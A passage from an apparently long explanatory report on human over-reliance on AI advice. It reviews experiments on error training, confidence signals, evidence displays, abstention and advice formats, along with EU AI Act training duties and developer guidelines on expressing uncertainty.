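In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether experiencing an AI's errors helps people identify new ones. The 234 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then with advice from an AI that highlighted the words behind its answer. They judged ten reviews, then eight practice reviews, then another ten. The AI was right on eight reviews in each set of ten.

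Three of the four groups practiced by "debugging" the AI. Participants judged whether its advice was correct and adjusted any highlights they thought misleading, then immediately learned what they had missed. Half of the advice in the practice reviews was wrong. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

| Groups that practised debugging | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice (relative AI reliance) | 38% | 30% |
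| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (relative self-reliance) | 64% | 61% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |

The first two figures add up to 102% before practice and 91% afterwards, where 100% would mean that participants could not tell right advice from wrong. They could hardly do so at the start, and practice did not teach them to. They mainly became less willing to switch, which was a mistake because the AI was right 80% of the time.

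He et al. suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early led people to underestimate it. Relative AI reliance fell most, from 43% to 29%, in the group that saw the AI's worst examples first. But participants had guessed at the start that the AI was right on only about six reviews in ten, and their estimates barely changed. The changes in reliance also did not differ significantly between the four groups, so the practice may not have caused the decline.

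The effect of training may depend more on the task than on the training method. People are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so someone who learns that the advice may be wrong still has no good way to check it. A control-room operator often can check, because the instruments show whether a diagnosis is right. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey studied 24 people running a simulated process-control system with an automated fault-diagnosis aid. Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later looked up more of the information needed to verify the aid's recommendations, though their checks were still incomplete. The people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least.

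That result is more promising because someone who looks at the right gauge can reject a wrong diagnosis and accept a correct one. But more checking takes time. The study is also weak evidence of how many errors such training would prevent, because it had so few participants.

People can also get this kind of practice on the job from a visibly imperfect tool. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised some of them. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent longer on the CVs than those with the better AI, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and made more accurate assessments. They also improved as they went on. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect.

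This result suggests that good software gives people little reason to stay attentive, and a course taken before they start using it may not counteract months of correct recommendations. Buying worse software to keep them attentive would still be risky. The recruiters' extra care made up for the weaker advice in this experiment, but it might not on a harder task or at the end of a long day.

### Knowing which facts matter

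Researchers have studied teaching people about AI far more than training them to use their private information. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few relevant trials, in which 116 French schoolchildren aged about 13 to 15 were given six science problems on paper and access to a chatbot. The chatbot had only the information a pupil typed, much like the chatbots in the Oxford medical trial. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half of the prompts left out facts that the chatbot needed.

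Two days earlier, 76 of the pupils had attended a two-hour workshop. They learned how language models work and fail, discussed faulty answers, and practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory reply. They then revised the prompts that didn't. None of the exercises used the science problems that came later.

The workshop pupils rejected 48.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 33.3% for the other pupils. They also rejected 25.6% of the complete ones, compared with 20.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is close to the pattern a good course should produce. After accepting an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils' final scores were also modestly higher.

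The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the classes may have differed beforehand. In addition, 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The statistical test of whether the workshop affected incomplete prompts more than complete ones was inconclusive. Rejecting a poor question is also easier than rejecting a wrong answer, because the pupils had the missing facts on the sheet in front of them. But patients face much the same task when they describe their symptoms, and a lesson on what to include might help them more than a lecture on how language models work.

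For professionals, the harder question is what to teach. A course for bail judges could draw on what the better judges said they consider, but other judges might not improve by copying them. The car-parts retailer had stronger evidence, because its experiment showed that buyers' overrides were profitable for new parts. It could teach buyers to override only for those parts, then repeat the experiment to see whether the training worked.

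### Who is owed training

In the European Union, the law on training protects people who use AI at work much more than people who use it at home. Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that develop AI systems or use them professionally to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. This duty applied from February 2025 and was not limited to high-risk systems, so it could cover a retailer's stock planners as well as a hospital's radiologists. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a requirement that the Commission and the member states encourage such training, so the 2024 wording may be out of date.

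Two other articles concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires deployers, such as an employer using the ranking software, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Overseers are therefore the people most clearly owed training.

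The amended Act delays these duties, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

Article 26 doesn't specify what the training must contain, how long it must last or how anyone should test it. An employer could give overseers a text like the one the Estonian students read and record them as trained, even if they then rejected more good advice than bad. A more useful record would show how many planted errors the overseers caught and how many correct recommendations they rejected.

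A consumer acting on an app's advice has no comparable right. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, and Article 4 covers staff and others who operate a system on an organisation's behalf. Article 50 generally requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but not to teach them how to judge its answers.

The closest equivalent is in the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Manufacturers of devices for lay people must ensure that they can use them safely and accurately, "if necessary after appropriate training and/or information", and must reduce the risk that users misinterpret the results. These rules cover apps that count as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot usually doesn't count, because its developer hasn't marketed it for diagnosis or treatment, even if many users ask it about their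 symptoms.

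## What the design of the recommendation changes

A company can't train everyone who uses its app, but it decides what they see on the screen. Some design changes improve the recommendation itself. Fuller map data would do this for drivers, and the rebuilt packing algorithm did it at Alibaba. Other changes are meant to help people use imperfect recommendations, by showing how reliable a recommendation is, putting the evidence beside it, getting people to think before they read it, or withholding it when the software's confidence is low. These measures differ in how much expertise they require, since anyone can understand a red light but finding what is wrong with a diagnosis takes medical knowledge.

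### A traffic light for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) tested a reliability signal on 72 physicians trained to use AI. As in the team's earlier trial, the physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

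The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the researchers planned to make the signal. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation. The colour depends on the mean of the three ratings, $\bar c$, and on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, $b$:

$$\text{signal} = \begin{cases} \text{red} & \text{if } \bar c < b \\ \text{orange} & \text{if } b \le \bar c < 100\% \\ \text{green} & \text{if } \bar c = 100\% \end{cases}$$

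A green light therefore requires complete confidence from all three models. If the benchmark accuracy is 90% and two models are completely confident, the light turns red only when the third model's rating is below 70%. One of the three models, GPT-5.1, also wrote the advice, so only two ratings come from other models.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference in the three cases with sound advice, the gain in the faulty ones was about 15 points. But the signals may also have encouraged physicians to accept sound advice, and the average doesn't show how much each effect contributed. It also doesn't show which signal helped, because the same physicians saw both.

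The benchmark accuracy is the same for every case, so by itself it can change how willing physicians are to follow the advice but can't help them tell which advice to reject. It could still correct a false impression. The people judging hotel reviews, for example, believed their AI was much less accurate than it was. But benchmark accuracy may differ from accuracy on the cases at hand. Half of the recommendations in this trial were faulty, so any figure well above 50% would have overstated their accuracy.

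The traffic light varies from case to case, but it depends on the three models making different mistakes. If they make the same mistake, all three may rate the wrong advice highly, and the light will be orange or even green. A physician who doubted the advice might then drop those doubts, and would have been better off without the light.

The trial was probably an easy test in this respect, because the researchers planted the errors. GPT-5.1 may readily spot a flaw that someone else inserted into its answer, but it is more likely to be confident in its own mistakes. Other models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so the light could work less well in a hospital than it did in the trial.

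Even without shared errors, a signal like this produces false alarms. Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and the light turns red for 70 of the wrong ones and 180 of the right ones. Only 28% of the 250 red lights would mark an error. A physician can examine each of these cases and keep the good advice, which a patient usually can't do. A red light might still be a sensible reason for a patient to call a doctor.

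The trial tested only physicians, but evidence suggests that laypeople also respond to signals of this kind, even uninformative ones. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people recruited online assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a percentage for the system's certainty, and the researchers made high certainty as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Participants still accepted 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. They could not have known that the percentages were useless, and following them would normally be reasonable. But a company that displays a poor confidence score can expect its customers to act on it.

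### Evidence on the same screen

The fact-checking study was mainly designed to find out how people use evidence and explanations. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false, and participants could click to read two documents behind the verdict. One document showed that the claim came from a distorted quotation, and that the original said a well-placed windmill could generate that much energy in three years or less.

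Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage.

| | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
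| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

Overall, people accepted 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People given an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, presumably because the explanation had already summarised it.

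These results look better than those of most laypeople in earlier experiments, but the choice was also easier because someone who doubts a verdict can ask for more research without knowing the right answer. With software that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, people who behaved like these participants would set aside about 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts and 239 of the 900 right ones. This would only take extra time if further research settled those cases correctly, but if people had to replace each verdict with a guess, they would lose far more right answers than they gained.

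The study can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group could see it. It does suggest that people will look at evidence if that is easy to do, since all but three of the 208 participants opened some of it. In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, which Warren and colleagues cite for comparison, a language model's answers came with links to outside websites, and people clicked at least one only 22–28% of the time. Convenience is a plausible reason for the difference, but the tasks also differed, and participants in the fact-checking study had little else to do during their five minutes.

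Evidence helps people without subject knowledge only if they can understand it. Recognising that a document contradicts a claim about windmills takes little more than careful reading. When Warren and colleagues piloted the task by asking a few volunteers whether each claim was true or false, the volunteers often read the documents and ignored the AI. Medical evidence can be much harder to use, and even dermatologists often thought that a language model's citations supported its wrong answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify. Displaying evidence may therefore help least when people most need help judging a recommendation.

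Users also have to judge the sources of the evidence. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. Some participants still tried to judge the sources' quality, and took statistics as a good sign. Outside an experiment, misleading pages can also contain statistics.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing designs make people think about a case before they rely on the software. In the version Warren and colleagues describe, the user has to predict the answer before seeing the system's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared cognitive forcing designs with ordinary explanations, using online participants. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Answering first also takes time, which a doctor in a busy emergency department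 may not have.

Some users may benefit less than others. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people with a low "need for cognition", meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking, are more likely to over-rely. In the 2021 experiment, cognitive forcing helped these people less than it helped those with a high need for cognition.

People who answer first can still be misled by wrong advice, as many of the Swedish doctors and students who diagnosed eardrums were. Answering first may also make people reluctant to give up a wrong answer, and in Berger and colleagues' datasets, keeping a wrong answer did more harm than following wrong advice. Neither result measures the effect of answering first, because all of these participants did so. But there is reason to expect little benefit from it when the software is usually right and the user's first answer is a guess.

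Cognitive forcing therefore depends heavily on subject knowledge, which a radiologist reading a scan has and a patient usually lacks.

### Three ways to advise on sepsis

Designers can also encourage independent thought by offering less specific advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The researchers' AI system compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under each of 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors.

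When the researchers checked the system against the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the treatments doctors had chosen. That advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex cases, such as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems. The experiment used only complex cases because doctors are most likely to want help with them.

Each physician read up to six cases and saw the system's advice on all but one. Some saw the single treatment with the lowest estimated risk, others two or three options to consider, and others one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had scored every possible treatment in advance.

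| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

None of the three formats significantly changed the physicians' performance compared with working unaided. The only clear difference between formats was that physicians made better decisions with the single recommendation than with the options to avoid, which is evidence against the idea that less specific advice leads to better decisions.

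Unlike the doctors in the eardrum study, physicians given a single recommendation did much better than they would have by copying it. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones, so they did not do better by accepting only the good ones.

Sivaraman and colleagues found a more useful pattern in how often physicians chose treatments close to the recommended one, such as the same vasopressor decision with slightly more fluid. When the recommendation was good, physicians chose these less often than they did without advice. When it was poor, they seemed to choose them more often, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further from the recommendation. The physicians may have started from the recommendation and corrected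 it. Under the definitions for yes-or-no decisions, this counts as overriding the advice, even though the advice may have helped them.

Physicians showed more signs of over-reliance with the other formats. Those given options to consider became more likely to choose one of them, whether the options were good or poor. When the system wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Some complained about receiving opposing suggestions with similar confidence. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the longer lists drew attention away from the patient, while a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case. Little evidence supports the second part of that explanation, since only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, five of them in the single-recommendation group.

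Correcting a recommendation that is almost right also requires subject knowledge. A critical care physician can see that a recommended dose of fluid is roughly right but too low for this patient. Someone without medical training would probably have to accept or reject it whole. The result may not even apply to physicians whose software makes cruder mistakes, because a small change to a badly wrong plan usually leaves it wrong.

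### Software that sometimes stays silent

Some software gives no recommendation when it is likely to be wrong, which researchers call abstention. This leaves users with fewer errors to catch and improves the average quality of the remaining advice, but users get no help with the cases that are hard for the software.

Suppose software would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases but withholds 150 of its recommendations, 60 of which would have been wrong. Of the 850 recommendations it gives, 95% are right. But 90 of the 150 it withholds, or 60%, would also have been right. A user who follows every recommendation they receive therefore benefits from the withholding only if they can decide more than 60% of the withheld cases correctly. A specialist may well do so. A layperson may need the software to direct them to other help.

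Abstention could also change how people respond to the advice an AI does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied this with 455 American adults who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two equally good answers among four or five options. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's response, and could then change their answer.

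In one group the AI gave advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to be useful. For that group, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer on those.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
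|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The AI's abstentions made the self-rated experts more willing to accept its later advice. The other participants became less willing, but that drop could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. The experts' willingness hardly changed over the session when the AI sometimes abstained, but when it always advised, their acceptance of advice that would have corrected a wrong answer seemed to decline from 56.7% to 41.4%.

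Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental effort. The self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others found it equally demanding either way. The experts may have tired of comparing every recommendation with their own opinion and stopped doing it. But the researchers estimate that mental effort raised the experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, a small part of the 15-point difference. They also measured effort after the decisions, so it is hard to know whether the change in effort or the change in acceptance came first.

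Another possible cause is that the AI that always advised also disagreed with participants more. On two of the middle decisions, it recommended switching to the other good answer even if the participant had already chosen a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that these disagreements put the experts off, but that group included only 55 self-rated experts.

### Feeling expert and being expert

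The "experts" in the abstention study were the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest on average, and nobody checked their qualifications. High self-ratings can reflect experience, but also general confidence or ignorance of how much there is to know.

In this study, the self-rated experts were much more confident than the others but only slightly more accurate. On the first two decisions, before any abstention, their average confidence in their initial answers was about 75 out of 100, compared with about 56 for everyone else (inferred from the published averages). They chose one of the good answers about 79% of the time, and the others did so about 74% of the time. When the researchers grouped participants by the accuracy of their first answers instead of their self-ratings, accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstention.

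A company that used self-ratings to decide who should receive less advice would therefore select confident customers, only some of whom would decide well alone. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest measuring perceived expertise with a short questionnaire when people start using a system. That might help keep confident users engaged, but a few test cases would be a better way to find out who can manage without advice.

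The researchers expect the effect to extend to professionals, who tend to be both confident and skilled. This is plausible, and the veterans in the Indian IT-support study were also reluctant to use good advice. But none of the participants in the abstention study were making decisions as part of a job, and the session lasted about 15 minutes.

The AI's advice was also always sound, and the researchers withheld it at random. This isolates people's reaction to silence, but it doesn't test the main purpose of such a system, which is to hold back errors. Participants also never had a chance to reject bad advice. If silence makes confident people accept more of the remaining advice, it could make them accept more of the errors that get through.

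### Guidelines for chatbots

Many people now get recommendations from general-purpose chatbots, which show no traffic light, so whatever signal users receive is mostly in the wording. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models tend to write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong, and that users can mistake this for reliability. Warren and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment, also by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance.

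Two leading developers have published guidelines on how their models should express uncertainty. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and to do so more clearly when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

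In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks them to convey no more and no less confidence than they have. It accepts that people may depend on a source they can't easily check, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, as long as the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is.

These documents state what the developers want from their models and are not evidence of how the models behave. Even a model that accurately reports its confidence can mislead people if that confidence is high when its answers are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliably calculating a language model's certainty remains difficult.

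Hedging is also useful only if it varies with the risk of error. OpenAI's guidelines advise against vague disclaimers for this reason. The chatbot in Sichuan added a warning nearly every time it discussed antibiotics, and warnings that frequent give a patient little help in deciding which recommendation to doubt.
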